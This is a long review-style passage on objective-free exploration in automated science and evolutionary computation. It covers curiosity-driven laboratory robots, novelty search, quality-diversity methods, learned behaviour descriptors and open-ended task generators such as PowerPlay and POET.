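In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) gave a robot a different way to explore. The robot mixes four oils, places four drops of the mixture on a soapy, alkaline solution, and films them for 90 seconds. The droplets may swim, split or merge, and a program computes their average speed and average number from the video.

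To choose a recipe, the program picks a random combination of speed and droplet number as a target. It uses earlier results to work out which recipe is most likely to hit that target, makes it, and then picks a new target. Many targets are physically impossible, but trying to reach them still leads the program to unusual recipes. By contrast, most recipes chosen at random produce droplets that barely move.

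The researchers ran this method and a random choice of recipes three times each, with 1,000 experiments per run. At 27 °C, the exploring robot covered 73% of the observable range of behaviour on average, compared with 22% for random choice. It needed 128 experiments to match the variety that random choice produced in 1,000. It also made 395 recipes whose droplets moved faster than 3 millimetres per second, compared with 29 for random choice, although it had not been told to look for fast droplets. At the robot's usual rate of 300 experiments a day, each run would take three to four days.

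The discovery in the paper's title came from a run that seemed to have gone wrong. In the third run of the first set, no droplet moved faster than 5 millimetres per second, though droplets had done so in the first two. After checking the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, the researchers suspected the room temperature, which they had not recorded. New runs produced 93 fast recipes at 22.6 °C and 395 at 27 °C. With randomly chosen recipes, the numbers were 19 and 29, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then studied the effect themselves, identifying six stages of droplet motion and tracing an early burst of speed mainly to one oil dissolving and a later one mainly to the chemical breakdown of another.

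Grizou and colleagues conclude that their method made the discovery possible. The evidence for this is good when the method is compared with random choice, but they did not compare it with an optimizer. *A recursive microfluidic platform to explore the emergence of chemical evolution* describes earlier work in which a robot bred droplet recipes over many generations to increase qualities such as movement and division. A robot breeding for speed would also have made many fast recipes, and a sudden drop in the droplets' top speed would probably have been just as noticeable. A robot breeding for another quality might have missed the effect.

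The program didn't detect the anomaly either. It had no thermometer, and its rule didn't call for comparing one run with another. Grizou and colleagues chose the four oils. They also chose speed and division, because these resemble the movement and reproduction of simple living things. They acknowledge that this choice may have introduced a human bias that limits what the robot can discover.

The same laboratory later tried both approaches on gold nanoparticles. The robot in Salley, Keenan and colleagues (2020), *A nanomaterials discovery robot for the Darwinian evolution*, optimized, and found new ways to make shapes chemists already knew. The robot in Jiang, Salley and colleagues (2022), *An artificial intelligence enabled chemical synthesis robot for exploration and optimization*, explored first and found five categories of nanoparticle in about 1,000 experiments. It then optimized particles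 with the desired optical properties, reaching yields of up to 95%. The two projects were not a controlled comparison, but they fit the expectation that exploration finds more kinds of product while optimization improves a chosen kind.

### Molecules with unusual combinations of properties

A program that sets itself random targets needs to know the range from which to draw them. Terayama, Sumita and colleagues (2020), in *Pushing property limits in materials discovery via boundless objective-free exploration*, object that such a program may miss anything outside the range its designers expected. Their method, BLOX, needs no range. It predicts the properties of each untested molecule and gives the molecule the score

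novelty = D(results so far) − D(results so far and this molecule),

where D measures how far a set of results is from being evenly spread. The highest score goes to the molecule that would do most to even out the spread, which is usually one far from the crowd.

The researchers tested BLOX on 100,000 molecules from a database of drug candidates. They used quantum-mechanical simulation to compute two properties of a molecule, the wavelength of light it absorbs and how strongly it absorbs that light. After 200 simulations, random choice had found only molecules that absorb between 200 and 500 nanometres, with intensities below 0.8, while BLOX had found many beyond 500 nanometres and many with intensities above 1.

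One simulation took about 30 minutes, so 200 of them took around four days on the researchers' server. The full search of 2,000 took about 41 days, and simulating the whole database would have taken more than five and a half years. Terayama and colleagues then picked eight unusual molecules and measured them in the laboratory. Seven absorbed light at nearly the predicted wavelengths, and the eighth gave no measurable spectrum in any available solvent. Five were coloured, and the researchers suggest they might serve as harmless dyes, for example in solar cells.

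Four of the five absorb long wavelengths only weakly. A program designed to maximize absorption strength would have missed them, while one designed to search for long wavelengths would have found them, so the advantage of BLOX is that nobody has to choose between these goals beforehand. Its success also depends on the prediction model. With a neural network, which needs a lot of data, BLOX did no better than random choice in the early stages.

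BLOX chose which simulations to run, and people did all the laboratory work. *NIMO* now offers BLOX to laboratories with robots and recommends it for building broad libraries of materials and finding outliers.

### Mapping first and optimizing afterwards

Exploration can also serve an ordinary goal. In *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for a better material for optical memory, which stores data by switching between a disordered and a crystalline state. A larger optical difference between the two states lets a device hold more levels of data. They made a wafer with 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium, and gave their program, CAMEO, control of an X-ray beam to examine them.

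CAMEO began by mapping the phases, the regions of composition that share a crystal structure. Properties often change sharply at the boundaries between phases, so the map shows where unusual materials might be. Once the map had met an 80% convergence threshold, CAMEO switched to optimizing, using an upper confidence bound plus a term for the distance to the nearest boundary. On its 19th measurement, after about ten hours, it reached a boundary mixture whose optical difference was about three times that of the standard material. Measuring all 177 mixtures would have taken 90 hours.

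Afterwards the researchers ran 100 simulated searches with each of several methods. CAMEO needed no more than 20 measurements to come within 1% of the best material in 31% of its searches, compared with 10% for an upper confidence bound method without the map. CAMEO's average lead peaked at about 35 measurements, so an optimizer would also have found the material, but later. Optical data that people had collected before the search began accounted for 25 of those 35 measurements, leaving about ten for everything else, including the decision to explore first.

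People chose the three elements, the property, the 80% threshold and the weight on phase boundaries. In every cycle, an expert also had to work out the optical difference from raw data before CAMEO could use it.

### Searching for a subset that somebody has described

Chitturi and colleagues observe that scientists often want to find a subset of materials with particular properties, rather than the single best material or a complete map. In their method, Bayesian algorithm execution, the user writes a few lines of code that would pick out this subset if every property were already known. The program runs this code on its predictions to choose the next measurement. One version, MeanBAX, measures whichever predicted match is most uncertain. Another, InfoBAX, runs the code on many plausible functions relating materials to their properties, then chooses the measurement with the highest expected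 information gain about which materials belong to the subset.

The first test used a model that predicts the size of titanium dioxide nanoparticles from four conditions, such as acidity and temperature. The researchers wanted to find all the recipes that give uniform particles with one of six radii. The second test used measurements of two magnetic properties for 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. In both tests, the new rules found more of the wanted materials than pure exploration, random choice or a standard optimizer that handles several properties at once. The optimizer did especially badly in one of the alloy tasks because it searches for alloys with extreme properties, and those were not the wanted ones.

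Pure exploration was about as good as the targeted rules at predicting which nanoparticle recipes would qualify, because the nanoparticle system was smooth enough to learn as a whole. It did worse on the alloys because it took measurements in regions that nobody had asked about. MeanBAX found matches sooner, but InfoBAX did better in longer searches because it sometimes measured outside the subset to learn the subset's shape, so some exploration helped even when people had fully specified the goal.

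All of these tests used existing data or models, not a working laboratory. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey, adds that the method has beaten strong alternatives only when few quantities vary.

### Comparisons on electron microscopes

The most direct comparisons date from 2026 and use microscopes. Taking an image of a sample is quick, but measuring a spectrum at every point is slow and can damage the sample. In *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026) trained a model during the experiment to predict a signal from the small patch of image around each point. They compared expected improvement, pure exploration and a novelty rule that they adapted from Tang and colleagues. The novelty rule draws one plausible function from the model and selects the point where the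 signal it predicts is farthest from earlier results.

In 300 steps on recorded data from a ferroelectric film, expected improvement soon settled on one small area. Pure exploration also did this, though less severely, while the novelty rule kept moving around the sample and covered the range of signals sooner. On a second recorded sample, all three rules found about the same range of signals, but the novelty rule visited more kinds of structure. The researchers then ran each rule live for 100 steps on an electron microscope, using a mixture of nanoparticles. The novelty rule again covered more kinds of structure. It took only about 0.03 seconds longer than the others to choose each measurement, and the measurement itself took about three seconds under every rule.

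A novelty rule is designed to increase coverage, so these results provide little evidence of whether the extra variety was useful. Pratiush and colleagues also note that nobody can tell during an experiment whether a program is stuck in one area or has found the area with most of the interesting behaviour. People also chose the signal that steered the rules, which for all three in the live experiment was the X-ray emission from selenium. In this version, the program compares new signals only with the top fraction of earlier ones, ranked by a criterion that the user sets, so the novelty score itself includes a human preference.

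Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, examined what an exploring program learns. A controller had a fixed amount of time on a microscope simulated from recorded data, and decided when to take images and when to measure spectra. In some runs, its reward was the rise in the strongest signal found. In others, it was an intrinsic reward, the fall in the model's uncertainty about 32 fixed images, which was weighted more heavily as the model gained data. Kalinin tested each reward with three kinds of model, 12 times per combination, and checked the predictions against 300 measurements withheld from the controller.

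With a random forest model, as expected, a greedy search for strong signals found stronger ones than exploration did, and exploration gave more accurate predictions over the whole sample. With a neural network, exploration did better at both. A third model, which combined a neural network with a Gaussian process, was especially good at finding the strongest signal when it explored. Exploration can therefore beat a greedy search at finding strong signals, though all the runs used a single sample.

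The intrinsic reward was a poor indicator of learning. For two of the models, reductions in uncertainty after a measurement were almost uncorrelated with reductions in the true error. For the neural network the correlation was negative, so its uncertainty tended to fall as its error rose. Exploring still helped in the long run, but the reward alone could not have shown whether a controller was learning. Kalinin considered testing the model on held-out measurements, but this would have used microscope time and carried the same risk of overfitting as a small sealed audit. Simple rules, such as alternating images and spectra in a fixed order, were also hard to beat.

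### What current laboratories ask for

Self-driving laboratories still rarely explore without an objective. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), researchers used one to make thin films of a compound for which they had found no earlier experimental report. They gave the program five processing conditions to vary and had it improve the three qualities their fast instruments could measure. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) mentions a project that connected the language model GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory, where the model optimized the production of proteins without living cells in six rounds. In both cases, people had decided what to make before the first experiment.

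Researchers can measure how much a laboratory has gained when it has a goal. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found that reported improvements in results differ by a factor of more than 100 and tend to peak after 10 to 20 experiments per quantity the program can vary. Exploration has no comparable figure because researchers don't agree on what it should look for.

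Laboratories also find it hard to judge whether a product is new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the A-Lab as a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials. It became known for a report of 43 new ones. The original paper has since been corrected, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that it is now safer to say the A-Lab made target compounds than to say it discovered 43 new materials. A program rewarded for novelty would have received its reward long before the paper was corrected.

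The same work proposes choosing experiments by a score that combines both aims:

score = expected usefulness + η × expected information gain − λ × cost − κ × risk.

With usefulness set to zero, this becomes pure exploration within limits on cost and safety. A physical laboratory can't drop those limits, because a wrong command may break an instrument or waste a scarce material. Someone still has to choose λ and κ, and decide how many bits of information would justify the risk of damaging a microscope.

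## Novelty search and who decides what counts as different

The droplet robot's program measured how fast droplets moved and how many there were. Two recipes that matched on both measures counted as giving the same result, even if one made round droplets and the other made long ones. Any program that looks for variety needs a rule for which results count as different, and the short list of measured features it compares is called a behaviour descriptor. Novelty search rewards a program only for results that differ from earlier ones, so almost everything it finds depends on its descriptor.

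### An archive of unusual results

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, built novelty search on evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring ones. The score normally measures progress towards an objective, but they replaced it with a score for doing something new.

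Their candidates were small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze. The program repeats these steps:

1. A new network steers the robot for 400 time steps, and the program records the robot's final position as the behaviour descriptor.
2. The program compares this position with those of the 250 networks in the population and those in an archive of earlier results, and finds the 15 nearest.
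3. The network's score is its average distance from these neighbours.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the result goes into the archive.
5. The networks with the highest scores produce altered copies.

With k neighbours, the score is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, i-th nearest neighbour).

Early robots mostly run into a wall. Hitting a different wall earns a reward until robots have hit all the nearby ones. After that, a robot has to steer around a wall to end up anywhere new, so the networks get better at steering even though the program never rewards good steering. The archive stops networks from earning a large reward by returning to places the population has left.

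The noisy-television problem can also affect novelty search. If the descriptor included a random sensor reading, every run would look new, so novelty would not steer the search in any particular direction.

### Mazes with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search in two mazes with a program that differed only in its reward, which was higher the closer a robot ended to a target point. A third program assigned scores at random. Both mazes had dead ends near the target, so a robot had to move away from the target before reaching it.

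| Reward | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the target | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, compared with 56,334 for the goal-driven program. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the target worked no better than assigning scores at random.

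*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) added a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor was the position of its centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for walkers rewarded for distance. The best walkers travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. A robot that begins to swing its legs usually falls over at first, so rewarding distance penalizes leg swinging, although walking depends on it.

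Novelty search's advantage almost disappeared when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Novelty search then solved it in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-driven program in 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Robots could now end up somewhere new just by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction. Other researchers later ran an experiment on a task with a much larger range of solutions. Selecting for novelty alone also gave no advantage over selecting for performance there, but they could use novelty to improve an ordinary search.

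Physics limits what oil droplets can do, much as walls limit a robot, so a search for new droplet behaviour without a goal may soon run out of trivial variations. A program that invents mathematical definitions has no such limit, and could keep producing trivial variations forever by changing one clause at a time.

### The argument against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley think objectives often fail because they reward results that resemble the goal, while the stepping stones to the goal may look nothing like it. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together. A later chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in deciding which way to go. It also points out that natural evolution has no final objective, and that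 technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley go further and ask whether setting an objective in advance might itself do harm. They ask this partly because of Picbreeder, a website where visitors "breed" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like, with no preset target picture.

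The maze supports the argument better than the historical examples do. A score based on the remaining walking distance would have guided the robots well, but nobody can compute that distance without already knowing the route. Many ambitious scientific goals probably have the same problem. The historical examples are weaker because technology as a whole can lack a fixed goal even though most inventors have one, as the Wright brothers did in wanting to fly. Picbreeder has no target picture, but its visitors apply their own taste at every step, so it supports doing without fixed objectives but not without human judgement.

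Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. They recommend it mainly for tasks where the objective misleads, the possible behaviours are limited, and people have a good intuition about how to describe behaviour. They also say the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". The program had no information about the target in the maze, but Lehman and Stanley chose to measure novelty by the robot's final position because the task was to reach a particular place.

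### One best solution for every kind

Novelty search gives no reward for improving a solution after finding it. Quality-diversity search adds that reward by looking for many good solutions that differ from one another. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program divides each feature into ranges. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight give a grid of 100 cells, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far in those ranges. After filling some cells with random designs, the program repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of its robot, and measures the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds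 a slower robot.

A short, heavy robot therefore competes only with other short, heavy robots, even if its parent was tall and light. This keeps designs that an ordinary optimizer would discard, and some of them become ancestors of faster robots in other cells. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments, the best design the method found also tended to be better than the best one from ordinary search. Some cells stay empty, either because no such robot is physically possible or because the program never finds one.

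With ten ranges per feature, eight features would give a grid of 100 million cells, so a user can choose only a few features. Mouret and Clune present letting the user choose them as an advantage. For example, a drug company that wants to know how a molecule's effectiveness varies with its size and production cost can choose those two features. They don't claim that MAP-Elites works without human goals, since the user decides both what is good and what is different.

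### Two descriptors for one robot

Suppose a robot explores a maze from a starting point at (0, 0), with positions in metres. One program uses the final position as its descriptor, and another uses the total number of wheel turns. Both use the average distance to the two nearest neighbours as the novelty score. The archive contains three earlier results:

- Robot A pushed against a wall at (2, 0), with its wheels slipping, for 20 turns.
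- Robot B drove in circles and ended where it started after 60 turns.
- Robot C entered a dead end at (0, 3) after 26 turns.

Two new robots have just finished. Robot D entered an unexplored corridor and stopped at (6, 8) after 24 turns. Robot E got stuck at the same wall as A, but turned its wheels 100 times.

| New robot | Novelty by final position | Novelty by wheel turns |
|---|---|---|
| D, in the new corridor | 8.4 | 3 |
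| E, stuck at the old wall | 1.0 | 57 |

Both programs run the same algorithm, but the first makes copies of D and the second makes copies of E. After thousands of attempts, the first has probably collected a set of networks that can reach most parts of the maze. The second has networks that turn the wheels 5, 50 or 500 times, and all the robots may still be stuck at the first wall.

Neither collection is wrong. An engineer who studies tyre wear would prefer the second, in which the robots differ in how much they wear their tyres. The first would look repetitive to them because it may contain many robots that turn about the same number of times.

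Recording both features still leaves a choice, because the program has to combine metres and wheel turns into one distance. If one turn counts as much as one metre, E is more novel, with a score of 57 against 9 for D. If one turn counts as much as ten centimetres, D is more novel, with 8.4 against 6.2 for E. Somebody has to set this conversion rate, and rescaling every feature to the same range just sets a different one.

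### Descriptors that hide the way forward

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) measured how much a poor descriptor can hurt novelty search. In one experiment, each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid. All four began in one corner, and the goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner. The other three were irrelevant. They ran each version 70 times, with up to 2 million attempts per run.

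When the descriptor included all four points, 29 runs failed. The program spent much of its effort on new arrangements of points that did not matter. When the descriptor included only the first point, the program needed about 63,000 attempts on average.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then made the descriptor coarser in two ways. First, they folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that mirror-image squares, which are equally far from the goal, counted as the same. The average fell to about 27,000 attempts. Second, they folded the grid along the other diagonal, so that squares near the goal counted the same as squares near the start. This descriptor distinguished just as many squares as the first, but only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded, because a point that had nearly reached the goal no longer counted as new.

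Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that a good descriptor groups candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success. They formalize this as descendant fitness probability, the probability that a candidate's descendants will reach a given level of performance after a certain number of generations. But computing it would require already knowing how well every candidate performs, which would make the search unnecessary. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem, and they find it ironic that a method meant to ignore performance relies on knowledge of what leads to it.

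Lehman and Stanley's own tests are more encouraging. They recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which made a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as fast as before. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all positions in one square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, the program solved the maze, though it took about three times as many attempts. Distance from the target worked much worse as a descriptor, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. It treats robots at the same distance as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of the target, so a robot on the right path may not count as new if another has already reached a dead end at that distance.

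Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the extra positions did no harm in the hard maze because a robot's earlier positions there largely determine where it ends, so recording them added little new information. In the medium maze, where this link is weaker, recording eight positions made the search slower than recording only the last. In a third, star-shaped maze, eight positions worked much better than one, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that too many different robots got stuck in the same narrow corridors, but they are not sure. If experts cannot predict which descriptor will work in a small simulated maze, they are unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar area of science.

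In all these experiments, a descriptor succeeds if the search reaches a goal that people chose. A research program with no goal has no such test, so a descriptor that counts wheel turns would be as legitimate as one that records positions.

### Letting a network learn the descriptor

One way to reduce the designer's influence is to have a program learn how its results vary. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an image or other raw data into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the original from that list. If the reconstruction is good, the list must contain most of what differs between images, so a search program can use it as a descriptor. The quality-diversity algorithm AURORA works this way.

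*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) applies AURORA to Lenia, a smoother version of Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours' states, and simple rules can produce moving, lifelike patterns. Lenia's cells can take any value between off and on. Some of its patterns move, keep their shape or grow.

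Nobody has to choose features such as size or symmetry for AURORA, but people still decide what data the network receives. The maze robot's autoencoder would probably learn something close to position from pictures of the maze taken from above, and something close to wheel turns from a log of the motors.

The network's measure of error is also a choice. Suppose a picture of 256 by 256 cells shows broad stripes and one creature that covers 25 cells. The creature takes up about 0.04% of the picture, so a network can omit it and still reconstruct almost everything, though a biologist might care only about the creature. The autoencoder keeps whatever accounts for most of the difference between pictures, which may not be what matters most.

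### Five descriptors for the same patterns

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested whether a set of patterns that is varied by one measure is also varied by others. They built five descriptors for Lenia patterns, each with eight numbers. Three were hand-made and described textures, outlines, and general statistics such as how active the cells were. Autoencoders learned the other two from a large database of Lenia patterns. One used whole pictures, and the other used small patches because the first represented fine detail poorly.

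For each descriptor, a program picked random targets and changed earlier settings to try to reach them, somewhat as the droplet robot did. The researchers repeated each 5,000-run search ten times. They then measured the variety of the patterns by all five descriptors. To do this, they divided each of the eight numbers into 20 ranges and counted the combinations of ranges that contained at least one pattern.

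Every search produced great variety as measured by its own descriptor and little as measured by the others. This was equally true of learned and hand-made descriptors. The search that used the texture descriptor found only vertical stripes, with every possible spacing. The descriptor's designers had wanted to capture textures in general, but stripes of different widths were enough to count as varied under their formula.

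Etcheverry and colleagues conclude that no single kind of variety is the interesting one, because interest depends on the observer and their goals. Their system, HOLMES, therefore learns many descriptors. It starts with one autoencoder. When that network stops improving, the program sorts the patterns into two groups and gives each group a new autoencoder, which may later split too. After 11 splits, the program has 23 networks. A single autoencoder trained during the search almost stopped changing its features after 200 patterns, whereas the networks in HOLMES learned very different features from one another.

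The researchers then compared compact, creature-like patterns with stripes, spirals and similar patterns that spread without limit. With a single autoencoder, the search found many different creatures but few kinds of spreading pattern. HOLMES found more of both than random choice did. When a simulated user also rated the groups of patterns after each split, HOLMES found still more variety in the category that user preferred. The ratings took only about 66 clicks over the whole search.

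HOLMES also made what may be the best discovery by any of these methods. In fewer than 15,000 runs and without any ratings, it found creatures that emit other patterns. The original Lenia paper had left open whether such creatures exist. By comparison, people needed about 40 years to find the first self-copying "spaceship" in the Game of Life. A search for variety can therefore find something that experts value, at least in a simulated world already popular for its lifelike patterns.

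People still influenced this result in several ways. They gave HOLMES only the picture after 200 time steps, which leaves out movement, and they recognized the emitting creatures among the patterns it found. To measure variety within each category, they checked which of the five descriptors best matched a person's judgement. The outline descriptor matched that judgement 98% of the time for creatures, and the statistical descriptor 92% of the time for spreading patterns. An earlier project, *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019), learned its descriptors without human labels but also evaluated them by a human category, the number of different "animals" they helped to find in Lenia.

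### Borrowing human captions, or asking people

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a descriptor that contains human judgement from the start. Its method, ASAL, uses CLIP, a neural network trained on a huge collection of images and accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images and the texts that fit them have similar embeddings. ASAL runs a simulation, embeds pictures of it with CLIP, and uses the embeddings to guide its search. Two pictures that people would describe in similar words usually have similar embeddings, even if few of their pixels match.

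This avoids the problem of the tiny creature on a striped background, as long as people would mention the creature. For the same reason, CLIP may miss differences that people seldom write about. For example, a network trained mainly on ordinary pictures and captions might represent X-ray patterns from two different crystals almost identically, even though the difference matters greatly to a physicist.

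*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on ASAL, explains that researchers use such models partly because they represent human notions of what is interesting. Other systems ask language models directly what is interesting. The 2025 paper focuses on ASAL's "supervised targets", where a person specifies what the simulation should look like and an optimizer searches for a match. This means the search again has a human goal, as well as a human descriptor.

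Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF) makes the human contribution explicit. People look at three results and say which of two is more like the third. The program learns a descriptor that matches their answers and searches for results that vary on it. For the maze robots, an engineer interested in routes would put D far from A and E, while one interested in tyre wear would put E far from A and D.

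QDHF needs more human work than an autoencoder, and it cannot learn differences that its human judges miss. But its users know whose judgement they are relying on, and can ask different people if the results look wrong. CLIP relies on the judgement of millions of people who wrote for other purposes and never saw the simulation. The judgement in AURORA comes from a designer's decisions about data and error, which are easy to mistake for properties of the patterns themselves.

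### The search for a neutral measure

None of these experiments suggests that a neutral descriptor exists, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that one does. If every possible group of the five maze robots counts as a property its members share, there are 32 properties, including the empty group, and any two robots share exactly 8. If all properties count equally, all pairs are equally similar. This result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after the argument that a duckling resembles a swan as much as it resembles another duckling. A program can rate some robots as more alike than others only if it gives some properties more weight.

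The best candidate for a neutral measure may be one based on compression. Lehman and Stanley mention a universal distance between behaviours that Faustino Gomez derived in 2009 from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions. Roughly, two records are close if knowing one makes the other much shorter to describe. This works for any kind of data without a list of features. But knowing one recording of static doesn't shorten the description of another, so the two are as far apart as records can be, and a search for variety by this measure would collect static. People would still have to choose what to record and which compression program to use.

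Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss novelty as one of several proposed measures of what is interesting. If a system can encounter everything in its world many times, a drive towards rare things eventually leads it to visit everything equally often, and it stops learning. If the world is too large for that, what counts as novel depends entirely on how the system groups similar things. Science is the second case, since no laboratory will ever make every possible molecule.

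Using many descriptors at once, as HOLMES does, makes a search less likely to miss what a particular user cares about, but it also gives the search more ways to produce variety that nobody cares about. Lehman and Stanley noticed such variety even with a single descriptor. Long after reaching the target, novelty search can keep producing more complicated networks that steer the robot to slightly different places in the same maze. Each network does something no earlier one did, but Lehman and Stanley concede that a person watching would find the results underwhelming.

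## Systems that generate their own tasks and environments

Novelty search in a single maze eventually finds only small variations, and other intrinsic rewards also run out in a fixed world. In Little-Zoo, for example, only 5,000 of the 25,000 goals are possible. An agent's success rate on each of these can rise from 0 to 1 at most, so its signed learning progress can never total more than 5,000. A larger world only delays the point at which the rewards run out, and adding random events does not help. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that an agent can keep improving only if it keeps acquiring useful information about its environment, which random events do not provide.

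Some researchers have therefore built systems that invent new tasks or environments while they learn. These systems can invent far more tasks than they can practise, so they need a rule for choosing among them.

### PowerPlay and the easiest unsolved problem

In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed searching for a task and its solution at the same time. The system has a problem solver, such as a small program, and a list of tasks the solver can already do. It tries out pairs of a new task and a modified solver. It accepts the first pair for which it can show that the old solver fails at the new task, while the modified solver succeeds and can still do everything on the list. The new task then joins the list and the search starts again. Because the solver must keep every skill, the system cannot make progress by forgetting a task and relearning it.

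PowerPlay's search favours short, fast candidate programs. In one version, a program of L bits gets a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times as long as a 20-bit one. If nothing succeeds, the system doubles the total time and tries again. It therefore takes up whichever new task is quickest to invent, solve and check. Schmidhuber mentions the complaint that scientists often invent problems to suit their methods, and presents PowerPlay as a formal version of that habit.

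The quickest tasks are often trivial. If answering one string of bits with another counts as a valid task, the system could keep storing arbitrary answers, each in an unused part of its memory. Schmidhuber expects this to stop because the system will eventually run out of memory and have to find short solutions that cover several tasks at once. Long before then, reusing old code may also be quicker than writing new code. A task can also consist of doing an old one with less time or memory, and designers can require a minimum saving so that the system does not keep making only tiny improvements.

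In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the method on a neural network, which often reused parts of its earlier solutions. This supports the prediction about reuse, but only among tasks the system had invented. Schmidhuber concedes that practice on such tasks may not help with a task that someone else sets, and may even slow the search for its solution.

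### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that moves the walker's hips and knees. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if the walker falls. It solves the course if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

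POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

1. It trains each agent on its own course.
2. At intervals, it makes altered copies of courses on which the agent scores at least 200. A copy might have wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.
3. It tries out an agent on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50, which suggests that the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to courses unlike any it has made before.
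4. It also tests agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Each run kept up to 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones.

The fourth step, transfer, was essential. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright agent then replaced the crouching one on the flat ground and scored 349 after further training, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace an agent succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest of their three categories.

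To test whether the detours were necessary, the researchers trained new agents directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best score among five agents was 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 among high stumps, all far below the 230 that counts as solving a course. These agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses none.

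Wang and colleagues also tried a more conventional curriculum, in which an agent began on flat ground and the obstacles grew step by step towards those of the target course. With as much computation as POET had used, this often worked for the easiest of the three categories but not for the other two. All the targets were courses POET had already solved, so the curriculum could at best match it. The experiments are good evidence that some skills are easier to learn by working on other problems first. They do not show that POET would solve a hard course chosen by someone else, and Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee this.

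### Telling courses apart by who does well on them

The first POET described a course by a few features, such as gap width and stump height, and each feature had a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small neural network to compute the height of the ground at every point. The network can grow more complex over time, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

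With no list of features, the program needed another way to judge whether a course was new. Wang and colleagues had it test all current and past agents on each course and compare how the courses ranked them. Suppose agent A walks best on flat ground, B is second, and C is last because it wastes energy holding one leg high. If a gravel slope ranks them in the same order, the distance between the courses is zero, however different they look. A course full of stumps might reverse the order, because the raised leg is now an advantage. If the three ranks count as 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the distance between flat ground and the stumps is √2, or about 1.4.

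This behaviour descriptor requires no human judgement about terrain, whereas most of the descriptors for robots and patterns depended on human judgement. It still depends on a score for walking forward, which people chose. On the old terrain, POET needed about 82% more computation with this descriptor than with the hand-made features to produce the same variety.

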